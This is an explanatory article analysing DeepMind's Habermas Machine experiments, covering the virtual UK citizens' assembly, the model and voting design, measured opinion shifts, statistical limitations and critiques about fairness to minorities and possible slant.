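# The Habermas Machine tested in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample

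## How the assembly was recruited and run

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models (programs that generate text) that Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the machine drafts a "group statement", a paragraph meant to win the widest endorsement among the members. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. In April and May 2023, DeepMind tried the system in what it called a virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to mirror the UK population. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, reports the results. The study had 5,734 participants in all, most of whom came from an online research platform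 that takes whoever signs up.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and make recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have held large ones. Organisers first weight the lottery so that the members resemble the population. Experts, campaigners and affected groups then brief the members and answer their questions. The members discuss the issue in small groups with facilitators, and finally agree or vote on recommendations. The process takes time, as in Austria's 2022 climate assembly, which drew 100 people by stratified lottery, 84 of whom took part over six weekends.

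DeepMind's virtual assembly took three hours in total and mainly imitated the discussion phase. Participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, which limits what the test can show about a full citizens' assembly.

### The sample and the questions

The Sortition Foundation, a UK non-profit with experience of running citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 participants by stratified random sampling. It divided the population into groups by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, then drew people at random so that each group's share of the sample matched its share of the population.

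The sample was called representative on the basis of five demographic traits, and Tessler and colleagues list no political or educational trait among them. Organisers of real assemblies often add attitudes to their quotas, because two samples with the same ages and incomes can still differ in their views on asylum or Europe. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), who reused the study's data in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, found no record of political leaning in the public release, so outsiders cannot easily check how the 200 participants leaned. Even a perfect random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on an evenly split question.

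How many of the 200 took part in each question is harder to establish. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the assembly's open data to study vague wording, counts 344 rounds over the nine questions, or about 38 per question, where a round is one group working through one question. Its total of 1,720 participants is just 344 rounds times five seats. The agreement ratings give a better estimate. For eight of the nine questions, the cleaned data contain 612 winning statements with five rating slots each, but only 2,350 of the 3,060 slots hold a rating. That is a little under four ratings per statement, or about 147 per question at each of the two stages of a round. The empty slots are labelled "MOCK", which the paper treats as a control condition, though they may simply be fillers for absent members. Either way, the agreement ratings on a typical question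 come from about 150 people.

Hafid and colleagues give another figure, 174 full groups of five. However, they describe members voting on one another's opinions, which was part of a separate experiment according to the *Science* paper, so their figure may not refer to the assembly.

Every group worked through the same nine questions, three in each of three weekly one-hour sessions. Eight of them concerned what the country ought to do:

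- try to reduce the prison population
- raise the minimum wage
- raise the retirement age from 66 to 68
- make it easier for asylum seekers to enter
- apply to rejoin the European Union
- do more to encourage national pride
- provide free childcare for all from birth
- aim for net zero carbon emissions by 2050

The ninth question was whether the internet has been a net positive for humanity. All groups had the same agenda, so the researchers could later check whether opinions in separate groups had shifted in the same direction.

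The nine questions came from a larger pool. The researchers wrote 175 seed questions, prompted a language model to generate 10,000 more in the same style, and vetted these for safety, clarity and the risk of offensive replies, which left about 5,500. For the assembly, they chose topics that participants in earlier data collection had rated as highly important. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this let an AI system define the political agenda. This seems overstated for the assembly, because people wrote the seed questions, rejected some of the generated ones and supplied the importance ratings. But the assembly's 200 participants had no say in what they would discuss.

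### One round, from opinion to final choice

A round took about 15 minutes. On the prison question, for example, each member of a group of up to five had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. Most people gave a position and a reason for it. The machine turned these opinions into four candidate group statements. Members rated each statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality regardless of agreement, and then ranked the four. A ranked-choice count determined the winner.

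The members then wrote critiques of the winning statement, again in private. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce four revised candidates, which the members also rated and ranked. Finally, the members chose between the initial winner and the revised winner, and completed a short survey on whether the round had affected their views.

Members also rated a one-sentence "position statement" for each question, such as "we should raise the minimum wage", on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. They did this before the first round of a session and again after the last. The evidence on changes of opinion comes from these ratings.

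Group members never talked to each other and learned about one another's views only through the group statements. Tessler and colleagues call this caucus mediation, after the practice in which a mediator meets each party alone and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

According to one of the assembly's statements on prisons, which *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reprints, the country should try to have fewer prisoners because prison can harm people without benefiting anyone else. The statement calls for more community punishment and rehabilitation and fewer prison sentences, with prison as a last resort for people who are a danger to others. It also concedes that overcrowding may require new prisons, provided that rehabilitation does not suffer. The statement takes a side, but this concession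 might persuade some doubters.

The raw text of that statement continued with supposed closing comments from the participants, including praise for how the tool had helped them overcome their fear of working in groups. This material was cut, and similar cuts were made to 28 other statements.

Participants in the assembly tended to prefer the revised winning statement to the initial one. The groups from the online platform, which the study calls crowd-sourced cohorts, also chose the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time.

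### How the machine picks a statement

The machine consists of two models, one that writes and one that predicts what people will like. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that is weak by present standards. DeepMind fine-tuned them, meaning it trained them further on examples of a narrower task.

The language model that writes the group statements has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It learned from statements that earlier participants had rated as high-quality. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions in total. The model drafts 16 candidates for each statement the machine returns.

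The predictor, or reward model, is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. Its job is to estimate how each member would rank the 16 drafts, given that member's opinion and, at the second stage, critique. DeepMind trained it on the rankings of earlier participants, broken up into pairs: this person preferred statement *i* to statement *j*. The model assigns every statement a score *r* for a given person, and a standard formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into a probability:

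P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring draft's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. For a new group, the model scores all 16 drafts for each member, and sorting the drafts by score gives that member's predicted ranking.

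Specialised training seems to have mattered a good deal. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the *Science* paper's supplement, reports that DeepMind also tried its larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro as the predictor, with instructions but no fine-tuning. Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model.

What remains is to count the predicted ballots. The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins outright. The difficult case is the one in which no candidate does. Suppose nine voters rank three drafts, A, B and C, as follows:

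| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities run in a circle. The Schulze method looks for the strongest chain of victories leading from one candidate to another, and counts a chain as only as strong as its weakest link. From A to C there is a chain through B, with links of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6. From C to A there is only the direct win, with a strength of 5. A therefore ranks above C despite losing to it head to head. A also ranks above B, since its direct win has a strength of 7 and the chain back from B through C has a strength of only 5. A is the winner. (Five voters can produce the same kind of circle, but with three candidates it always ends in a tie.)

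More important for this use, the Schulze method prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Sixteen drafts written by one model from the same few opinions will include many near-copies. Suppose five of nine voters want a statement in favour of rehabilitation, which exists in two almost identical versions, and four want a rival. If the five split three to two, the rival wins an ordinary vote with four votes. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the rival by 5 to 4, so one of them wins. The LessWrong explainer also cites the method's fairly good resistance to strategic voting as a reason for the choice.

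The Habermas Machine's 2022 predecessor, developed at DeepMind by Bakker and colleagues, used "social welfare functions" to combine the predicted strength of people's preferences. Some of these functions weighted everyone equally, and one counted only the most dissenting member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this approach has to assume one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's.

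The machine repeats the whole procedure for every statement it shows, so each of the four candidate statements on a participant's screen had already won a simulated election. The group then held a real election among the four under the same rule. When the researchers removed parts of the system in the crowd-sourced cohorts, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

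### The human mediators and the other experiments

DeepMind compared the machine with human mediators only among crowd-sourced participants. It formed 75 groups of six, with 439 people in all, and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training in how to write a group statement and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred, worth up to about half their base pay. In each of four rounds, the other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine, without a critique stage.

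In a separate comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Length explains some of the appeal, because the machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements generally did better. The machine's lead in agreement ratings remained after correcting for length. The margin is modest, however, and the mediators were ordinary participants given instructions and an incentive, so the result does not show how the machine would compare with a professional facilitator. The assembly had no human-mediated groups, so there is no direct evidence of which statements the representative sample would have preferred.

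Two further experiments tested simpler explanations of the main results. DeepMind ran both with crowd-sourced participants, not in the assembly. People might prefer a revised statement just because it comes later and they have put work into it, so in the critique-exclusion experiment some revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after a correction for length. In the opinion-exposure experiment, group members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, which separates the effect of mediation from the effect of learning what others think.

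Tessler and colleagues say they preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the sample sizes and primary analyses of all seven evaluation experiments. The five registrations in their reference list cover the three main-task cohorts, the human mediators and the critique exclusion. None of the five titles mentions the assembly.

| Experiment | What it tested | Sample | Representative of the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
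| Main-task cohorts 1, 2 and 3 (three experiments) | Which parts of the machine matter, and whether it copes with topics absent from its training | 1,692 people in 349 groups | No |
| Critique exclusion | Whether critiques improve the revised statement | 245 people in 50 groups | No |
| Opinion exposure | Whether reading others' opinions is enough to reduce division | 372 people in 75 groups | No |
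| Human mediator | Whether groups prefer the machine's statements to a person's | 439 people in 75 groups | No |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | Whether the results hold outside the crowd-sourced cohorts | 200 people recruited, in groups of up to five | Yes, on five demographic traits |

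## Ratings before and after: how opinions moved

Participants rated the position statements before and after deliberating, and their opinions moved in two ways. Members of the same group ended up closer together, both in the crowd-sourced cohorts and in the assembly. In the assembly, separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on some questions, although they had no contact with one another. The first can happen without the second. If one group unites in favour of rejoining the European Union and another unites against it, both have converged internally, but overall opinion in the country has not shifted.

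### Agreement within groups

Tessler and colleagues measured convergence with a score called group agreement, the gap in percentage points between the share of a group that agrees with a position statement and the share that disagrees. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20, because 60% are on one side and 40% on the other. A 4 to 1 split scores 60, and a 5 to 0 split scores 100. Neutral members count towards the size of the group but towards neither side, so a group with four people in agreement and one neutral scores 80.

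The score doesn't measure how strongly members agree or disagree, so it stays the same when a member softens considerably, from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree". It also doesn't show which side has the majority, so a group that flips from 3–2 in favour to 3–2 against still scores 20.

In the three crowd-sourced cohorts that did the main task, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. All three gains were statistically significant, but eight points is a small change in terms of people. When one member of a five-person group crosses from the smaller side to the larger, as from 3–2 to 4–1, the score rises by 40 points. An average gain of eight points therefore equals one such crossing in every five group discussions, or one participant in 25. This is a net figure, so more people may have crossed in both directions and cancelled each other out. Some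 of the gain also probably came from moves to or from neutral, which are worth 20 points each.

About 23% of rounds also began without disagreement, so the groups in those rounds had no room to improve. If those groups stayed as they were, the others gained about ten points.

The share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, and by similar amounts in the other two. This larger increase is consistent with the eight points, because a 4–1 group becomes unanimous when one person changes sides. If all the additional unanimous groups had started at 4–1, they would account for about six of the first cohort's 8.6 points. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the rest of their group, though the published averages cannot confirm this.

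Crowd-sourced participants also reported after each round whether their view had changed. In 60.3% of cases they said it had not, in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in 4.6% that it had moved in some other way. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, people must have reported no change of view and still preferred the group statement. Presumably it expressed their existing view better than they had, or added points they could accept.

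Tessler and colleagues think that good statements allowed people to shift their views. They found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more the other members' starting positions influenced that participant's final rating. This fits their account, but people who were already open to the others' views might both like the statement more and move further.

Group agreement also rose significantly in the assembly. The article calls this "the same significant increase" as in the crowd-sourced cohorts but gives no number for it in the text, so "the same" may mean only that the assembly's gain was also significant. The sizes of the gains would be hard to compare anyway, because assembly rounds had slightly under four people rating on average, and in a group of four, one member changing sides can move the score by 50 points. The assembly also had less division to reduce. *A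 Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that only 203 of the 307 usable rounds on the eight policy questions began with members on both sides.

### Groups without the machine

Group members did not converge when they only read one another's opinions. In the opinion-exposure experiment, which used crowd-sourced groups without a mediator, group agreement changed by −0.5 points, with a standard error of about one point. This change is indistinguishable from zero, and a true gain of more than two points is unlikely. These groups differed significantly from the mediated ones (P = 0.006).

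This is the study's best evidence that mediation itself reduced division, but the comparison is imperfect. The control groups skipped the critique stage, so they had less to do and less time to reconsider. They were also recruited separately rather than randomly selected from the main cohort.

A bigger limitation is that reading a few paragraphs is a limited form of deliberation. In a conversation people can ask questions, answer objections and concede points. The article's summary overstates what the control participants did when it says they "directly exchanged views". Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, arranged live text discussions without a mediator for 391 groups of three people in the United States. The opinions of participants who had no AI help beforehand changed after the discussion. Opinions can change without converging,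 but the result suggests that unmediated discussion affects opinions more than the reading exercise did. DeepMind's control shows that mediation did better than reading, but not whether it would do better than discussion.

The published design describes no unmediated control in the assembly, so the assembly alone cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of spending an hour thinking about three political questions. The argument that mediation caused the assembly's convergence relies on the control from the crowd-sourced sample and on the assumption that the representative sample would have behaved the same way. That assumption is plausible, since the two samples gave similar results where DeepMind measured both.

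Tessler and colleagues conclude that opinions may have converged because of caucus mediation itself rather than anything particular to the AI. An exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* reports more broadly that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did.

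Two features of that experiment weaken the inference. The groups that preferred the human's statement had also read the machine's. The rounds that the human won were also not a random selection, and may have been the ones in which common ground was easiest to find. But the experiment had no critique stage and groups still converged, so the missing critiques are a less likely reason for the lack of change in the opinion-exposure groups.

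### Movement on the nine questions

On five of the nine questions, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift in opinion across the assembly, of the kind Habermas's theory would suggest.

| Question | Before | After | Evidence of a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong (P < 0.001) |
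| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Aim for net zero by 2050 | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Provide free childcare for all from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | Not significant (P = 0.16) |
| Apply to rejoin the European Union | No figure in the article | No figure in the article | No change |
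| Raise the retirement age from 66 to 68 | No figure in the article | No figure in the article | Not among the five shifts |
| Has the internet been a net positive? | No figure in the article | No figure in the article | Not among the five shifts |

The prison result is the clearest. If about 150 people rated the statement, a rise of 15 percentage points means about 22 more people agreed with it after the session than before. The average rating rose by 0.58 points on the seven-point scale. On asylum it rose by 0.51 points, and a minority in favour became a bare majority. These are large changes for a single hour without expert briefings.

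National pride gained as many percentage points as prisons, but the evidence of a shift is weaker. This is probably because the statistical test uses the full seven-point ratings, while the percentages count only which side of neutral each person is on. If many people move slightly from one side of neutral to the other, the percentages can change a lot while the average rating changes little. The same may be true of childcare, where opposition rose by eight percentage points but ratings did not change significantly.

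Opinions did not move consistently to the left or right. They shifted towards several positions associated with the British left, including fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero. But they also shifted towards encouraging national pride, which is more associated with the right, and drifted away from the more generous policy on free childcare. As Tessler and colleagues had expected, views on Brexit were entrenched.

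A shift in opinion across the whole assembly can also increase agreement within groups, which makes the two findings harder to separate than they appear. Suppose that 60% of the population agree with a statement, 40% disagree, and groups of five form at random. The average group agreement will be about 40 points. If everyone then reconsiders alone and support rises to 75%, the average in the same groups will be about 55, a rise of 15 points although no member has influenced another. By contrast, a shift from 39% to 51% support slightly lowers group agreement on average, because it brings the population closer to an even split.

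Part of the assembly's gain in group agreement could reflect a general drift towards positions that were already popular, such as fewer prisoners or a higher minimum wage. Isolating the influence of the groups would require testing whether people moved towards their own group more than towards the assembly as a whole. The article describes this kind of analysis only for the crowd-sourced cohorts, where the other members' starting positions did influence people's final positions.

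### How much could be chance

Tessler and colleagues call the nine-question analysis exploratory, meaning that they searched the data for patterns rather than testing predictions fixed in advance. That description applies to the shifts on individual questions even if the assembly has a preregistration that their reference list omits.

Running nine tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If opinions had not really changed, each test would have a 5% chance of giving P < 0.05, and nine independent tests would have about a 37% chance of giving at least one such result. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056. The results for prisons and asylum easily meet this stricter threshold. For national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, the article reports only that P was below 0.05 and calls the evidence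 "more marginal", which is not enough to show that they meet it.

Even so, at least one of the three shifts is probably real, though the published figures are not enough to tell which. If opinions had not moved on the seven questions other than prisons and asylum, three or more p-values below 0.05 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, assuming independent tests. The true probability is higher because the same people answered every question, so the tests were not fully independent.

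### Other explanations

Apart from chance, the ratings might have moved for reasons that have little to do with deliberation. The passage of time is the easiest of these to set aside, because participants gave both ratings of a question within one session. Anything they read or heard in the weeks between sessions came before the first rating or after the second, so ordinary political news is an unlikely cause.

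Repeated questioning is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who answer a question twice sometimes give a more moderate answer the second time, partly because some extreme first answers are careless. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares deliberation events with control groups that did not deliberate. The variance of opinions fell by more than 10% on 45% of the items after deliberation and on 14% of the items in the control groups, so some narrowing can occur when people merely answer again. The crowd-sourced control in DeepMind's study is evidence against this explanation, since its participants also rated their positions twice and their group agreement stayed about the same.

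People may also have changed their minds by thinking alone. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them reflective questions changed their opinions before they met their group. Assembly members also spent time alone writing opinions and critiques, and this private reflection could push many people in the same direction. The crowd-sourced control is less help in testing this, because Tessler and colleagues report only its group agreement, not whether its members shifted in a common direction.

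After an hour of rating statements of common ground, participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for agreement and shaded their final answers to please them. The control does not rule this out, because participants who only read one another's opinions had less reason to make that guess. The private format should at least have limited the wish to impress other members. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues add that participants in the study almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. That is evidence against coercion, but participants could still have tried to please the researchers without feeling pressured.

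Some of the shifts might also come from a habit of agreeing, because people who have just approved a series of group statements may tick "agree" more readily. The position statements affirmed the proposal in the question, and all five shifts went towards agreement. But if this habit were the only cause, support for rejoining the European Union should also have risen, and opposition to free childcare should not have. The researchers could have settled this by giving half the participants a negative version of each statement.

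In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of how it works, according to the summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. If so, some opinions may have moved because people deferred to the group statement on the grounds that an algorithm wrote it. The assembly cannot test this, since all its members knew the source of the statements and none had a human mediator.

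Vague statements are a less likely cause. People might appear to agree on a statement only because each of them reads it differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used language models to simulate readers with different backgrounds, and counted a statement as ambiguous if these readers disagreed about which concrete policies it supported. In assembly rounds that began with members on both sides, the more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents. However, this finding concerns ratings of the group statements, not the before-and-after positions.

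Tessler and colleagues also found no link between slanted statements and the direction in which groups moved. Of the remaining explanations for the shifts across groups, private reflection seems the strongest alternative to mediation. If reflection caused the shifts, people would still have changed their opinions, but a writing exercise might achieve the same change without a machine.

### Whether the changes lasted

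The published study describes no follow-up, so it doesn't show whether assembly members still held their new positions a week later. The schedule would have made a short follow-up easy, since the researchers could have repeated the first week's questions in the third.

The assembly's ratings are evidence of what people thought at the end of an hour's session. A government that wanted to act on the rise in support for easier asylum would need to know whether it lasted through the next few weeks of ordinary news and conversation. Longer follow-ups are possible. The political scientist James Fishkin, in *scaling dialogue for democracy*, draws on a large deliberation experiment whose organisers returned to the participants a year later, at the US midterm elections, to study whether the experience had affected their voting.

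## Analysis of the statements: were majority and minority treated fairly?

A group can become more united because its statement expresses a position everyone can accept, or because the statement favours the majority and the dissenters give way. The agreement ratings don't show which happened, so Tessler and colleagues analysed the text of the statements to estimate how much each one drew on the minority's opinions. Almost all of this work used the crowd-sourced cohorts; of the results below, only the test of whether statements that leaned towards "agree" changed people's minds comes from the representative sample.

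### How the position score works

Tessler and colleagues first used a sentence encoder called Sentence-T5 to turn every opinion and every group statement into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each question, they also encoded two short reference texts, one that agrees with the proposal (such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that rejects it.

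The line from the "disagree" text to the "agree" text is the position axis. A text's position score is the point on this line that lies closest to the text's own vector. If *d* and *a* are the vectors of the two reference texts and *x* is the vector of an opinion, then on a scale from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree) the score is:

s(x) = 2 × [(x − d) · (a − d)] / |a − d|² − 1

An opinion halfway along the axis scores 0. The score measures only the part of the vector that lies along the axis, which probably leaves out tone and much of the reasoning.

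The researchers then treated the score of each group statement as a weighted average of the scores of the members' opinions:

s(statement) ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A regression across many groups finds the weights that fit best. The minority weight is the sum of the minority members' weights. The researchers estimated the minority weight separately for each kind of split, such as 4–1 and 3–2, and averaged the results. If every member counted equally, a lone dissenter in a group of five would have a weight of 0.2, and a minority of two would have a combined weight of 0.4.

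The scores reflect people's views. The score of a participant's written opinion correlated at r = 0.64 with that person's rating of the position statement before deliberation, so scores and ratings share about 41% of their variation (r² = 0.41). That is respectable for a general-purpose encoder scoring a short paragraph, but any single score is still very noisy.

Of the group statements, 96% scored within the range of their own group's opinions, so the machine rarely wrote anything more extreme than what some member already thought. A sixth opinion drawn at random from the same pool as the other five would fall within their range two times in three, and the machine did much better than that. But the 96% is weaker evidence of compromise than it sounds, and it doesn't show whose side the statements favoured, because the range runs from the most opposed member to the most supportive and a statement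 just short of the most enthusiastic member's position would still fall inside it.

### The minority's share of the statement

In the crowd-sourced groups that began with a disagreement, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight in the initial statements was 0.29, matching its share of the group, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statements.

If all the majority's opinions score +1 and all the minority's score −1, the initial statement scores 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−1) = 0.42, and the revised statement scores 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × (−1) = 0.28. The revision moves towards the minority but stays on the majority's side. The minority would need a weight of 0.5 to bring the statement to the midpoint of 0.

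The revised statements gave dissenters somewhat more weight than their numerical share, but less weight than the majority. The standard error of the revised weight is 0.03, which puts the true average roughly between 0.30 and 0.42. Dissenters probably did receive extra weight, but it could be very small.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the machine then makes concessions. This is plausible, but the score does not easily distinguish a concession from a hedge. A statement that commits to very little will score near the middle of the axis, and the regression will give the minority a large weight even if the text contains nothing that the minority said. Participants preferred the revised statements, which is evidence that revision did more than make them blander. However, the article's main text does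 not report that preference separately for minority members, the people a concession should please.

The score can also miss real concessions. For example, the clause on new prisons in the assembly's prison statement may matter to doubters but hardly move the statement along the axis. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing that no average of the original opinions would capture. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* calls the analysis "pretty ad hoc" but agrees that a system like this needs some way to demonstrate its neutrality.

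The main text of the *Science* article contains no minority weight for the assembly. In the abstract, a sentence about dissenting voices is directly followed by the claim that the findings were replicated in the assembly, but the assembly results in the main text concern endorsement, group agreement, the preference for revised statements and shifts in opinion. A minority weight for the representative sample would have to come from the article's supplement, which contains further analyses of fairness, or from a new calculation, which outsiders could attempt because the assembly's data are public.

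The machine and procedure were the same in both samples, which is a reason to expect a similar weight. But assembly groups were often smaller and began with less disagreement, and a different mix of splits could change the average.

### Which side gained members

In the crowd-sourced cohorts, the initial majority grew after deliberation in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the initial minority grew in 20% to 26%. Overall, ratings moved towards the majority's position, and this shift was highly significant (P < 0.001 in the first cohort).

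Tessler and colleagues take the minority's gains as a sign that the statements did not just favour the majority. But minorities would sometimes grow even if the statements did not help them. Suppose each member of a 4–1 group has a 10% chance of switching sides at random. The minority then grows about 31% of the time and the majority only about 7%, because the majority has more members to lose. The article's main text gives no comparable figures for the groups without a mediator, so it is hard to say how much of the minorities' growth was random.

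By the same arithmetic, the shift towards the majority appears stronger than the raw figures suggest. If people changed sides at random, minorities should tend to grow, but majorities grew more often. Members of the minority must therefore have been considerably more likely to change sides than members of the majority.

This doesn't show unfair treatment, since the majority may have had better arguments. Deliberation also didn't always favour the view that more people already held, as the assembly's shift on asylum shows.

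### How outside raters judged the statements

A further 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated statements from the experiment with human mediators on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones (P = 0.001), less illogical (P = 0.022), less likely to express the writer's personal opinion (P = 0.028) and better at capturing the majority's view (P = 0.037). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view, summarised the opinions fairly or were polarising.

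The article's one-page summary is more favorable to the machine, listing "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated it higher. This may refer to the finding about the writer's personal opinion, because the judges' ratings did not differ significantly when they were asked directly whether a statement was a fair summary.

The evidence that the machine was better at capturing the majority's view is also weak. With nine comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is again about 0.0056, and only the result for clarity and informativeness meets it. The raters saw no revised statements, in which the minority gained extra weight, so their verdict on minorities doesn't cover those statements.

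### Whether slanted statements steered opinion

If the machine's statements tended to lean one way, participants might have drifted in that direction just from reading them. Tessler and colleagues tested for this twice, using the same basic method. They took the median position score of each group's opinions and calculated what fraction of the statements shown to the group fell on one side of it. They then checked whether groups shown more slanted statements moved further in the direction of the slant.

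In the crowd-sourced cohorts, the number of statements on the majority's side of the median had no significant link with movement towards the majority (P = 0.37). In the assembly, the number of statements on the "agree" side had no significant link with the share of people who changed their view to agreement (P = 0.152). The researchers conclude that bias in the language model does not explain the assembly's common shifts in opinion.

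That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A P-value of 0.152 could easily arise whether or not there is a real link. The assembly estimate was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. Taken at face value, a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" would have 11 percentage points more converts than a group whose statements never did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +25 points. This range includes 15 points, the rise in support for reducing the prison population, so the data do not rule out a steering effect of that size. Noise in the position scores also makes the measured slant less accurate, which tends to push the estimated link towards zero.

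A larger problem is that the test only compares groups with one another. If the machine had slanted its statements equally towards "agree" in every group, the test would have found no difference, yet opinion across the whole assembly could still have shifted. The statements might also be slanted in their choice of arguments rather than their stance, which the position score would largely miss. A stronger test would give deliberately slanted statements to randomly chosen groups and compare their shifts in opinion with those of the other groups.

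Later research gives some reason to keep checking for bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Although told to preserve the meaning of the human text, the models introduced slants on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. In a mathematical model of a social network, these small slants built up as people repeatedly read and responded to altered posts, much as if everyone had an extra, invisible neighbour with a fixed opinion.

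Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test the Habermas Machine, which differs from what they tested in that its users vote on the statements and can object to them. Those votes might filter out some slants, but they would be less likely to filter out one that most of the group already shares.

### Averages and guarantees

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the machine is fair to minorities only on average. An average minority weight of 0.36 could mean a weight of about 0.36 in every group, or 0.72 in half the groups and zero in the rest. Chooi and colleagues blame the Schulze method, which is majoritarian by design. If three members of a five-person group rank a draft first, it wins, even if the other two rank it last of all 16.

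They propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It lets any coalition block a statement, with a power that grows with the coalition's size. A coalition of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, and that set contains more than 70% of everything on offer. For the Habermas Machine's groups of five, the rule works out as follows, provided that the members of the coalition agree on which statements are worst:

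| Size of coalition | Drafts it can block out of 16 | Statements it can block out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 member | 3 | 0 |
| 2 members | 6 | 1 |
| 3 members | 9 | 2 |

A draft that two members rank last could no longer win the machine's simulated election. A lone dissenter could block the three drafts they like least at that stage, but none of the four statements that the group members themselves vote on. This guarantee is modest in small groups, but the Schulze method gives a minority no such protection.

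Chooi and colleagues also see a danger in the Schulze method's protection against vote-splitting. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting draft. That draft wins because the method treats the 99 neutral drafts as if they were one. Under the veto core, even a small minority could block it, since almost every alternative is better for them. Chooi and colleagues add that the protection strictly holds only when every voter treats the drafts as interchangeable, so merely similar drafts can still affect the outcome.

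The experiments used preferences that ChatGPT simulated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes picked statements that fell well short of the guarantee, whereas statements that language models wrote to find common ground tended to come close to it. This is partly reassuring for the Habermas Machine, whose drafts come from a model trained for a similar purpose, but the evidence includes no real voters.

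A fairly good reply to the objection about the voting rule is that the rule is a separate part of the machine, so designers can replace it without retraining either model. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call it a transparent lever and note that a different rule could deliberately amplify minorities. Chooi and colleagues similarly propose a veto rule for use inside the machine.

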